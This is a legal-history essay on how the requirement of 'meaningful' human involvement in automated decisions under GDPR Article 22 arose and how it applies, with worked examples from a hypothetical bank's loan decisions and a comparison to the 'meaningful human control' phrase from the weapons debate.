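# "Meaningful" human involvement in automated decisions under the GDPR, and its relation to "meaningful human control" of weapons

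## The GDPR rule on automated decisions and the phrase from the weapons debate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious consequences for a person. In 2017 Europe's data-protection authorities wrote that human involvement takes a decision outside this restriction only if the involvement is "meaningful". By then campaigners and diplomats had spent several years discussing a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", in the debate over autonomous weapons.

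The standard example of an automated decision is a decision on an online loan application. An applicant fills in a form on a bank's website, and a program combines the answers with a credit history into a score. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, and a refusal appears on the screen seconds later. Nobody at the bank has looked at the application. Now suppose the bank first sends each refusal to a clerk, who sees the program's result and clicks "confirm". The applicant gets the same answer for the same reasons, perhaps a few minutes later. Has a human now taken part in the decision?

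### The law and its vocabulary

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds organisations directly in every member state, and it also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or with others, and is responsible for it. In the loan example, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is the controller. A separate credit agency that worked out the score is normally a controller too, for the data it holds.

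Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as job performance, economic situation, health or reliability. Credit scores are produced this way, but an automated decision need not involve profiling. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which set out the authorities' reading of Article 22, use speeding fines as an example. A fine that follows automatically from a camera reading is an automated decision without profiling. If the amount depends on a record of the driver's habits over time, the decision also involves profiling.

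### How Article 22 works

Paragraph 1 gives data subjects a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The processing may consist of profiling. The Working Party's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. Decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places can be similarly significant. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but the Working Party thought regular adverts for high-interest loans might reach it if they were aimed at someone already in financial difficulty.

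Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a right that the applicant has to invoke or a ban. The bank may run its program until somebody objects if it is a right of that kind, but needs an exception before it refuses anyone by machine if it is a ban. The wording gives some support to the first reading, because paragraph 1 uses the word "right" and sits in a part of the GDPR whose heading begins "Right to object". The Working Party nevertheless chose the second. Recital 71 lists cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise unlawful, and a ban protects people who never take any action. Most legal scholars agree that it is a ban, according to Lazcoz and de Hert's *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2022), which cites Luca Tosoni as an exception.

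Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. A controller may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. The Working Party interprets "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. But it accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift them. An authorising law might cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, and it must contain its own safeguards. Lazcoz and de Hert adopt another scholar's comparison of Article 22 to Swiss cheese, because of its large holes.

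Paragraph 3 requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to give people at least a way to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, which paragraph 3 does not. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself. Recital 71 also says that such a measure "should not concern a child". Because this wording appears only in a recital, the Working Party did not read it as an absolute ban on automated decisions about children, but it advised controllers not to rely on the exceptions for them as a rule.

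Paragraph 4 sets stricter limits for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls "special categories". These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, a health insurer that uses a program to set premiums cannot rely solely on the exception for automation necessary for a contract if the program uses medical records. The insurer also needs either the customer's explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it needs suitable safeguards.

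This wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop those changes. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected it to do so in February 2027. The 2016 version remains the law until the two sides agree on a final text.

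### What the clerk's click would change

A human can be involved before or after the decision. If someone takes part beforehand, the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing and paragraph 1 does not apply. If the decision is fully automated under one of the exceptions, a human looks at the case afterwards when the data subject asks for it under paragraph 3. Lazcoz and de Hert call the first a human in the loop and the second a human on request.

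If the clerk's click does not count as meaningful human involvement, the bank can justify its refusals only by contract, law or explicit consent. It must tell applicants that a machine decides and roughly how, and if it relies on contract or consent, it must let them have a person reconsider the refusal. If the click counts, Article 22 does not apply. The bank can then justify the processing on any of the GDPR's general grounds, including its own "legitimate interests", which in the Working Party's view can never support a decision under Article 22. Applicants keep their general rights to see their data, to have errors corrected and, in some cases, to object, but they lose the specific right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

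So weak human involvement before the decision could deprive the applicant of stronger human involvement after it. The applicant probably wouldn't know this had happened. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the human in the loop can be invisible to data subjects, who have no individual right to be told about that person or to have access to them.

### Where the GDPR uses the word "meaningful"

Article 22 does not specify how much a person has to do. Paragraph 1 uses the word "solely", and paragraph 3 refers to "human intervention" without qualifying it. Recital 71 likewise refers to recruitment "without any human intervention". Regulators sometimes explain the rule to the public in similarly unqualified terms. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated "where it is carried out without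 human intervention".

Taken literally, those words could mean that one click is enough, because a person has intervened. But the text also supports the opposite conclusion. Paragraph 1 is about what a decision is *based* on, and a clerk who confirms every result without looking at anything else adds nothing to that basis, so the refusal still rests on the score alone. The Working Party took this second view in 2017 and used the word "meaningful" to separate real involvement from a token gesture.

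The word "meaningful" does appear elsewhere in the GDPR, where it describes information. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a controller that makes decisions under Article 22 to give the data subject "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 12 provides for standardised icons that would give people a "meaningful overview" of what a controller intends to do with their data.

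The Working Party explained what makes information "meaningful" when a bank refuses an applicant. The bank must tell the applicant enough to understand the reasons, namely which main characteristics went into the score, such as past arrears or insolvency records, where the bank got them and why they matter. It need not publish its algorithm or describe it in full technical detail. The applicant must be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision. That test does not carry over to the clerk, who may understand the score and still have no power to depart from it. Lawmakers had put "meaningful" into the GDPR before the Working Party applied it to human involvement, but they had attached it to the duty to give information.

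### The authority of the guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, which described itself as an "independent European advisory body", brought together the data-protection authorities of the EU member states. It was named after Article 29 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. It adopted its guidelines on automated decisions on 3 October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018, a few months before the GDPR began to apply.

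The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) then replaced the Working Party. At its first plenary meeting, on 25 May 2018, it endorsed the Working Party's guidelines on the GDPR (EDPB, 2018). The endorsement allowed for later revision, and the Board has since replaced some of the guidelines. Its list, *Endorsed WP29 Guidelines*, marks those on consent and data breaches as superseded, but not those on automated decisions.

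Endorsement did not turn the guidelines into law. They set out how the authorities interpret the GDPR, and because those authorities also investigate complaints and impose fines, a bank that ignores the guidelines risks a fine. But it can challenge a fine in court, where the judges are free to read Article 22 differently. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on EU law, and in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The guidelines can still persuade judges. Lazcoz and de Hert report that district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam have followed the Working Party's view of Article 22 as a ban. The requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" is likewise an influential interpretation of the word "solely" that the legislature never voted on.

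### The phrase from the weapons debate

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some air-defence systems already do this against incoming missiles, and critics fear the spread of weapons that do the same to people. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that states require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Diplomats took up the phrase in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The phrase appealed to governments that disagreed about much else, partly because nobody had specified how much control was enough, who had to exercise it, or when.

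The group's name refers to Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The GDPR also has an Article 36, about consulting a data-protection authority before starting high-risk processing, but the group has no connection to that provision or to any other part of the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR would not help someone an army's targeting software had picked out, because the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law or to what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

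The Working Party could have borrowed the word "meaningful" from the weapons campaigners, whose phrase was about four years old when it adopted its guidelines. The dates don't prove that it did, because it could also have found the word in the GDPR itself. Even if it borrowed the word, what counts as meaningful may be quite different for a bank clerk than for a military commander. It is therefore an open question whether the two phrases share an origin, a meaning, or only an adjective.

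## How the word "meaningful" entered data-protection guidance

The idea that a person's part in a decision can be too small to count is older than the GDPR. A legal scholar had described it by 2000 in an article on the law that Article 22 replaced. The rule behind that law dates from 1970s France. The word "meaningful" seems to have been added only in 2017.

### From the French act of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

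In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) traced the rule to sections 2 and 3 of the data-protection act that France adopted in 1978. Section 2 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile, while public authorities and companies could use one as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Section 3 gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. By Bygrave's count, fewer than a handful of countries had similar provisions before the EU acted.

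Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required each member state to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. "Solely" has the same function as "only basis" in the French act. Member states could implement the article as a right that people had to exercise or as a ban, so the later dispute about Article 22 of the GDPR was already possible under the Directive.

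The European Commission, which drafted the Directive, gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that people should have a part in decisions that matter to them. The Commission wrote in 1990 that if a powerful institution bases a decision solely on someone's "data shadow", that person can no longer influence it. The second was that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so the Commission feared that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

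That second fear applies to the bank clerk who confirms every refusal. But Article 15 covered only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Read literally, it didn't cover this clerk's decisions, because a person who defers to the score still takes part.

In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave suggested that the rule may have even older roots in due process and "natural justice", the principles of a fair hearing before an unbiased decision-maker. On this account, the main concern was to protect human dignity by having people shape, and stay responsible for, decisions that seriously affect others. Machine errors and discrimination were additional concerns. So data-protection lawyers had their own reasons for wanting a human involved in decisions well before anyone proposed a similar rule for autonomous weapons.

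### Bygrave's reading of "solely"

Bygrave's article appeared in 2000 in *Privacy Law and Policy Reporter* and again in 2001 in *Computer Law & Security Review*. Its interpretation of "solely" brings the clerk back within the rule.

On the strictest reading of "solely", no decision would ever be wholly automated, because somebody always writes the program. Article 15 would then have no practical effect, so Bygrave treated "solely" as a relative term. On this reading, a decision is automated if the human involved "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A decision may carry a person's name and still be automated if it originates in a computer and nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes a formal decision.

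Under this test, the clerk's click does not count as meaningful involvement, because the clerk confirmed the program's refusal without assessing it. That would be different if the clerk had studied the file before agreeing with the program, even though the applicant would still be refused.

Bygrave also thought that decision-makers had to understand the machine they were using. The Directive gave people a right to know the logic involved in an automated decision, and an organisation can't explain logic that its own staff don't understand. It would therefore have to document the steps and keep the documents at hand. Bygrave thought that, after a successful objection, the controller had to review the criteria behind the decision critically but did not have to change them or add new ones.

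Courts seem to have had little to do with this. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. Bygrave had written in 2000 that fully automated decisions of this kind still seemed far from widespread, which may partly explain the lack of cases.

### The advice paper of 2013 and the British paper of 2017

The Article 29 Working Party adopted its *Advice paper on essential elements of a definition and a provision* on 13 May 2013 and sent it to the EU institutions, which were then negotiating the GDPR. The paper was mainly about profiles. The Working Party wanted the new law to define profiling and to regulate the creation of profiles as well as the decisions that follow from them. It also wanted people to be able to refuse a decision based on a profile, or have it reconsidered "with the safeguard of human intervention", and it wanted controllers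 to provide for "human intervention in defined cases". It did not specify how much the human had to do or describe the intervention as "meaningful".

They came closer to that question four years later, through a UK consultation. On 6 April 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, asked organisations for their views on the GDPR's profiling rules to inform the UK's contribution to the Working Party's forthcoming guidelines. The ICO warned readers not to treat its initial thoughts as guidance. It wrote in its *Feedback request* (2017) that the word "solely" needed further consideration, but provisionally took it to cover processes in which "a human exercises no real influence on the outcome of the decision", for example when a result is not assessed by a person "before being formalised as a decision".

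The ICO's wording is very close to Bygrave's. Both texts contain the phrases "real influence on the outcome" and "before being formalised as a decision", and two writers are unlikely to have chosen both independently. The ICO cited no source at this point, so it may have taken the wording from Bygrave's article or from a text in between, such as a textbook or older guidance. However, it dropped Bygrave's requirement that the influence and assessment be *active*. Without that word the test is easier to pass, because a clerk who glances at a score could claim to have assessed it.

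The ICO then asked its readers whether "solely" excluded "any human involvement whatsoever" or only human actions that influence or affect the outcome. Organisations had until 28 April to reply and to describe their own arrangements. IAB UK, a trade body for digital advertising, answered that the question was not relevant to its sector. It said that staff helped to create the audience segments, but that matching adverts to groups of users did not lead to decisions with legal or other significant effects.

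Britain's ICO had extensive input into the Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines and "led the process", according to *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling*, a trade-press report by DataIQ. A single sentence in the trade press is thin evidence, but the documents support it. The ICO had explained profiling as gathering information about people and analysing their characteristics or behaviour patterns to place them in a category or make predictions about them. The Working Party used nearly the same sentence in its draft, followed by the same three examples. It also repeated, in almost identical words, the ICO's suggestions of codes of conduct for auditing machine learning and ethical review boards.

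The ICO had itself borrowed phrases from the 2013 advice paper, including "human intervention in defined cases", which reappeared in the 2017 guidelines. European data-protection authorities evidently reused wording from earlier texts when they wrote new ones. This doesn't show who added the word "meaningful". The ICO's April paper had used that word only for the information that controllers owe to data subjects.

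### The draft of October 2017

The Working Party adopted its draft on 3 October 2017. The section on "solely" first defines a decision based solely on automated processing as one with "no human involvement in the decision process", a definition Bygrave would have rejected if it stood alone. The Working Party then qualified it by adding that a controller could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applied automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decisions would still be solely automated.

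"Actual influence on the result" closely paraphrases the ICO's "real influence on the outcome", so this wording can also be traced to Bygrave's article. The Working Party's next sentence was new. Oversight of the decision had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" to qualify as human intervention, and the person doing it needed the authority and competence to change the decision. The Working Party also used "meaningful" in two examples, one of a mortgage lender that considers a credit score "with additional meaningful intervention carried out by humans", and one of an online loan that an algorithm grants or refuses "without any meaningful human input".

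The change in approach was perhaps more important than the change from "real" to "meaningful". Bygrave and the ICO had described when a decision counts as automated. The Working Party also described the person whose involvement would keep a decision from counting as automated. Controllers could aim to meet that description, and interested groups could argue about it.

### What the commenters asked for

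The Working Party invited comments until 28 November. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, welcomed the sentence on fabricated involvement in its *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2017), but thought the rest was not detailed enough. It pointed to research on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Its example was COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had allowed judges to use it in 2016. The judge still formally makes the decision, but the score can be decisive, especially if nobody has warned the judge that it may be inaccurate or discriminatory.

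Privacy International therefore wanted the human to be able to tell whether a profile was accurate, fair and free of discrimination. That person would need enough technical understanding to know how profiling goes wrong, and the system itself would have to be open to interpretation and audit. The group also objected to the draft's instruction that the reviewer consider "all the available input and output data". It argued that this was not always feasible with large data sets and machine learning, and that even doing so would not show that the involvement was meaningful.

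It also asked whether all decisions made by a model that nobody can interpret fall under Article 22, because no human involvement in them can be meaningful. Answering yes would have extended the ban to many machine-learning systems, however many people a controller employed to check them.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton & Williams, wanted a looser standard. The firm and 56 member companies fund the centre. *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017) asked the Working Party to accept that human intervention is "highly contextual" and can happen at any time in the process. A person might examine how the algorithm works, or its input data and results, to ensure a correct process and a fair, accurate decision. CIPL argued that any of these steps should take the decision outside Article 22.

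In a footnote, CIPL applied this reasoning to an advertiser that buys a list of people in financial difficulty and sends them adverts that exploit it. Nobody in this example looks at the individual who receives the advert. CIPL suggested that buying the list would involve the advertiser in the decision, and that the targeting was arguably no longer solely automated. Bygrave had considered and dismissed a similar argument in 2000, that human involvement somewhere in the preparation makes the result a human decision.

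CIPL's larger complaint was that the Working Party read Article 22 as a ban. It argued that lawmakers had dropped wording from the Commission's original proposal that pointed more clearly towards a ban, and that a ban would stop useful and harmless automation. The two complaints are connected, because human involvement is one of the few ways to avoid a ban, which gives businesses good reason to want it defined broadly. The definition matters less if controllers may automate freely until somebody objects.

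### What changed in the final text

The Working Party adopted the final version on 6 February 2018. It still read Article 22 as a ban and added several arguments for that reading in an annex. One was that explicit consent would make little sense as an exception to a right to object, since nobody can consent and object to the same processing. The Working Party still required oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture, and to be carried out by someone with authority and competence, but it changed some of the wording around these requirements.

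| Passage | Draft, October 2017 | Final text, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What the oversight must qualify as | "human intervention" | "human involvement" |
| What the person should consider | "all the available input and output data" | "all the relevant data" |
| What is missing when an algorithm decides on a loan | "any meaningful human input" | "any prior and meaningful assessment by a human" |
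| Record of the human's role | No instruction in this passage | The controller should record the degree and stage of human involvement in its impact assessment |

The first change cleared up a confusion between two human roles. The GDPR uses "human intervention" for the safeguard in Article 22(3), which applies only after a machine has decided. The draft used the same term for the human participation that keeps a decision out of Article 22 altogether. CIPL's comments reflect the confusion, as they start from the draft's passage on the safeguard and end with a conclusion about the scope of the article. In the final text, the Article 29 Working Party called the participation "involvement" and the safeguard "intervention", though not consistently, since the mortgage lender's staff still carry out a "meaningful intervention".

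The new wording on data probably came from the draft. CIPL's summary of the draft shows that the Working Party had already asked the person reviewing a decision under Article 22(3) to assess "all the relevant data", including anything the data subject adds. In the final version, it used the same wording for the person involved in making the decision. This addressed Privacy International's complaint that considering every available input and output is not always feasible, but not its other complaint, that looking at data is insufficient evidence of meaningful involvement.

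In the loan example, the Working Party changed "input" to "assessment" and required the assessment to be "prior". The earlier wording might have covered someone who typed in the applicant's details. The final wording requires a person to evaluate something before the applicant hears the result. This brought the Working Party closer to Bygrave than it had been in October, since Bygrave's test also depended on whether anyone had assessed the machine's result before it became a decision. The change also narrowed the freedom that CIPL had asked for, at least in this example, because a check made after the applicant hears the result comes too late.

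The instruction about impact assessments was the only wholly new element in the passage. A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before some high-risk processing. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Lilian Edwards had suggested that this assessment was the natural place to examine whether a decision is solely automated, and Privacy International had backed the idea. The Working Party now told controllers to use the assessment to "identify and record the degree of any human involvement" and the stage at which it takes place. In the Working Party's reading, the duty to carry out an assessment also covers systematic profiling that leads to serious decisions with some human participation. A bank that believes its clerk takes it outside Article 22 would therefore still have to describe the clerk's role in writing, and an authority could later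 ask to see that description.

In its passage on "solely", the Working Party did not answer Privacy International's question about models that nobody can interpret. It also did not adopt the group's proposal that the human should have technical training. The timing and content of the changes suggest that the comments had some effect, but other organisations may have asked for the same things, so the changes should not be credited to any one of them.

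### Did the adjective come from the weapons debate?

In April 2017 the ICO still used the phrase "real influence", so "meaningful" probably entered the drafting of the guidance during the following six months. "Meaningful human control" of weapons was already a well-established phrase among diplomats by then, so the word could have come from that debate.

The guidelines have a "Further reading" list of the texts that the Working Party took into account. None of the 25 entries in the draft concerns weapons or military technology. Most are opinions and reports on privacy and big data by the Working Party, the Council of Europe and national authorities. Others deal with financial institutions' use of data, the American data-broker industry and children's rights online, and one is a *New York Times* article on the algorithms behind New York City's services.

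The final list has 30 entries, and the five additions don't change the conclusion. Two are the Working Party's own guidelines on consent and transparency, and two are papers by Sandra Wachter and colleagues on explaining automated decisions. The fifth is a 2007 Australian government guide to automated assistance in administrative decisions. The drafters consulted it in January 2018, after the comment period had ended, so they were still looking for help in administrative law at that late stage.

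This makes it unlikely that the drafters studied the weapons debate and deliberately borrowed its concept. They acknowledged a newspaper article and a British parliamentary report on children and the internet, so they would hardly have left out a text they had used as the model for a central requirement. But the list is much weaker evidence about the origin of a single word, because people pick up words from conferences, newspapers and colleagues without noting the source.

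The list is also incomplete. It omits Bygrave's article and the ICO's paper of April 2017, although both contain the test of real influence on the outcome, which appears in the guidelines with only slight changes. The drafters probably took the substance of the test from these texts without listing them, so they could also have left out the source of the word "meaningful".

There are simpler explanations than borrowing from the weapons debate. The GDPR already required "meaningful information" about automated decisions, and the Working Party, which had to explain that phrase in the same document, might easily have reused the word for oversight. One of the organisations that answered the ICO in April could also have suggested it. "Meaningful" is also an ordinary English opposite of "token", the word the Working Party contrasted it with.

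The Working Party's choice of nouns is further evidence, though slight, against a borrowing from the weapons debate. In its passages on human involvement, it attached "meaningful" to intervention, input, oversight and assessment, but never to control. A writer with "meaningful human control" in mind might have kept the noun "control", but data-protection lawyers have a reason to avoid it. The GDPR already uses "controller" for something else, and when the Working Party wrote of control in its final text, it meant the data subject's control over personal data.

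The word "meaningful" may have been borrowed from the debate over weapons, but the published documents contain no evidence that it was. Minutes, internal drafts or the drafters' recollections from the summer of 2017 might settle the question. The history of the underlying requirement is much clearer. In 2000, Bygrave argued that a person must actively assess a machine's result and have a real influence on the outcome, thirteen years before campaigners proposed meaningful human control of weapons.

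## What the Working Party's test requires

The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines set four requirements for human involvement. The person involved needs to have actual influence on the result, have the authority to change it, have the competence to change it, and consider all the relevant data. The Working Party wrote that the controller "must ensure" that oversight is meaningful, but only that the person "should" have authority and competence and "should" consider the data. So it is unclear whether a reviewer who lacks one of the four always fails the test, or whether a supervisory authority may excuse a small gap.

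### The four parts

A reviewer can fail any one part of the test and satisfy the other three. A senior credit officer at the bank might have the authority to overrule the program, understand how it scores people and read every file in full. The officer still has no actual influence on the result if they confirm refusals even when they think the applicant should get the loan, because they assume the program has the better record.

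A reviewer has influence if they would turn a refusal into an approval when the file supported one. They don't have to change any results, since an officer who agrees with fifty refusals in a row may have had good reasons each time. A single case rarely shows whether a reviewer would overturn an unsupported refusal. The Working Party's example is someone who "routinely" applies profiles, which suggests looking at many decisions together.

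An analyst who reads the files and finds mistakes lacks authority if they can only write a note to the branch manager. The manager sometimes acts on these notes, so the analyst influences results but has no power to change them. The bank could still pass the test if the manager examined the case properly, because the manager would then be the human involved. An investigator therefore has to find out who in the organisation can really depart from the score. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) reports that national courts and data-protection authorities look at reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies.

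"Competence" is ambiguous. In EU law it often means legal power, which would add nothing to "authority". The Working Party probably meant ability, because it wrote "authority and capability" in its parallel passage on review after a decision. A new employee might have the authority to overrule the program, read every file and often reverse refusals, but think the score measures income when it estimates the risk of missed payments. Someone who only counted changed decisions would rate this employee highly. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reviewed decisions by courts and authorities in several countries and concluded that human review is rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it.

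The last part of the test concerns the data the reviewer considers. An experienced underwriter with full authority corrects some refusals, but works from a summary screen showing the score, income and debts. One applicant has written to explain that the old arrears date from a long hospital stay, but the letter is stored in another system that the underwriter never opens.

It is hard to say how much data counts as "all the relevant data". The legal scholar Maja Brkan, whom Lazcoz and de Hert quote, objected that a program may draw on many complex datasets besides the applicant's own, and that a person with limited capacity for analysis could hardly justify a different result. That is a good reason not to expect reviewers to recalculate the score. But the reviewer in the Working Party's own example has the easier task of taking account of "other factors in making the final decision". The underwriter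 could weigh the letter about the hospital stay without repeating the program's work. The objection remains serious if nobody can tell which facts the score already reflects, because the underwriter may then count the same arrears twice.

### Involvement before the decision and intervention after it

These four requirements apply to the person involved before a decision. The guidelines set similar requirements for the person who intervenes after an automated decision, under the remedy in paragraph 3.

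| | Involvement before the decision | Intervention after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Every applicant whose case the person assesses | Applicants who ask for it |
| What it settles | Whether Article 22 applies | Whether this applicant's result stands |
| What the person needs | "Authority and competence" | "Authority and capability" |
| What the person considers | All the relevant data | All the relevant data, with anything the applicant adds |
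| What happens if it is inadequate | The decision is solely automated, and the bank needs an exception | The bank has an exception but has broken one of its conditions |

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that human participation has to be meaningful in both roles, and they would add the word "meaningful" to both paragraphs. The only difference they find between the roles in the guidelines is that the later reviewer must also consider information from the data subject. They explain this by the purpose of paragraph 3, which is to let people contest a decision.

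The wording also differs. The Working Party asked for a "thorough assessment" only from the person who reviews a decision afterwards, and used the word "meaningful" only for the person involved beforehand. This suggests that both people need the same qualities but that the later one has to do more work. That is reasonable, because an applicant who contests a refusal has usually pointed to something that may be wrong, whereas many files that reach a reviewer beforehand are straightforward. A brief but real look could therefore be enough to take a refusal outside Article 22 but too little for a reconsideration under paragraph 3.

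The later review also covers fewer mistakes, because it happens only on request. Reuben Binns, in an article that Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, pointed out that people who wrongly received a benefit have no reason to complain, so reviewers will mostly see refusals. Some people also lack the time or resources to contest a decision.

### Hard cases at one lender

The test is easy to apply to a clerk who forwards every score to the applicant as a decision. The clerk has no influence on the result, even if the job description includes the power to depart from the score. Other arrangements at the same bank are harder to judge.

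Suppose an analyst with full authority decides each application but sees only the score. The guidelines support two answers to whether that decision is solely automated. In one of its loan examples, the Working Party described a human who decides "based on a profile produced by purely automated means" and treated this as a decision that is not solely automated. That seems to describe the analyst. But the passage on the test requires the person to consider all the relevant data, and this analyst has only the score. The analyst can either apply the cut-off, which adds nothing, or depart from it without a reason. In the loan example, the Working Party probably had in mind a person who knows more about the applicant than the profile shows, in which case this analyst does not meet the test.

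Now the bank gives the analyst each applicant's whole file, but the analyst spends only 40 seconds on it and gets through more than 600 files in a seven-hour day. The Working Party set no minimum time. Forty seconds might be enough for a one-page application from someone with no income and large debts, but nobody can read thirty pages of bank statements that quickly. The analyst would also have little practical authority to overrule the program if agreeing with it took one click, disagreeing took a ten-minute written justification, and the daily target was 600 files.

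*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of human oversight, argues that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. In this case, the bank's logs would show how long the file was open, but not whether the analyst was thinking about it.

Next, the bank lets the program approve loans and has a team examine every proposed refusal before it goes out. If the team does its work properly, the refusals are not solely automated, but the approvals are. Palmiotto describes a similar arrangement at Norway's immigration directorate, which automated positive decisions on some residence and citizenship applications and left the rest to caseworkers.

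According to Palmiotto, who agrees, Binns and Veale (2021) thought in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that Article 22 also covers favorable decisions. They compared the GDPR with the EU directive on data processing by the police, which restricts automated decisions with "adverse" legal effects. Lawmakers left that word out of Article 22. The bank would therefore need an exception for its approvals, most likely contract or consent. There is some reason to cover approvals, because a loan that the applicant cannot afford may do more harm than a refusal. On this reading, the bank also has to apply the test to each group of decisions. Binns and Veale warned that a process with generally adequate human input can still leave some people with none.

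A manager who sets the cut-off score in advance has more influence than anybody else at the bank, since moving it by a few points changes hundreds of results. The manager may also be highly competent in lending, but has never considered any particular applicant's data. The Working Party's example of speeding fines supports the view that setting a rule in advance is not enough. Somebody chose the speed that triggers a fine before the camera was used, and the fines still count as automated decisions. If general rules made in advance counted as involvement, Article 22 would cover almost nothing, as Bygrave had noticed about programming.

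### Shortlists and decisions in several stages

The hardest case is a shortlist. The bank has money for 200 start-up loans and receives 2,000 applications. A program ranks the applications. A panel of experienced lenders carefully reads the top 300 and picks 200, but nobody reads the other 1,700.

Whether a human was involved depends on which stage counts as the decision. If only the panel's choice counts, the bank can describe the whole process as human. If the program's cut also counts, 1,700 people were subject to a solely automated decision. Binns and Veale listed this uncertainty among five complications of decisions with several stages. Another is that early automation can rule out later outcomes, however good the human input at the end.

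The Working Party had come close to answering the question when it said that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might rely on the contract exception to sift them by software. The employer would not need that exception if having people choose from the shortlist meant that the whole process was not solely automated. By the same reasoning, the bank needs an exception for the 1,700 applicants whom the program excludes.

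Binns and Veale also raise the question of whether an effect has to be real or only possible. The cut made no difference to the applicant in 1,900th place, whom the panel would never have picked, but the applicant in 301st place may have lost a loan because of it. If Article 22 required a real effect, the bank could find out whom the article covered only by having someone read all the files, which is the work the bank wanted to avoid. It seems more workable to ask whether the cut could have deprived an applicant of a loan.

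The 300 people on the shortlist raise a different problem, because a panel that goes down the ranking and stops at the 200th acceptable file has let the program decide most of the outcome. In a 2022 review of the article for the online journal Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt thought its most significant point may be that the law focuses on the final decision and ignores how earlier automated steps shape the choices of whoever makes it.

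As a remedy, Davis and Schwemer (2023) proposed in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* to read "decision" broadly enough to include a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone. Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", gives this reading some support. They acknowledged the objection that it could make the word "solely" superfluous. If the program's ranking were itself a solely automated decision about all 300 people, it would no longer matter how carefully the panel worked.

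That counterargument is weak for the 1,700, because the cut is the last step in their applications and even a narrow reading of "decision" covers it. It is much stronger for the 300, because a broad reading would treat a diligent panel and a lazy one alike. For them, it seems better to keep the narrow reading and examine what the panel actually did. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases of this kind.

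### A ban or a right to object

All these cases assume that the bank must classify its process before it starts, which is true only if Article 22(1) is a ban rather than a right that applicants have to invoke.

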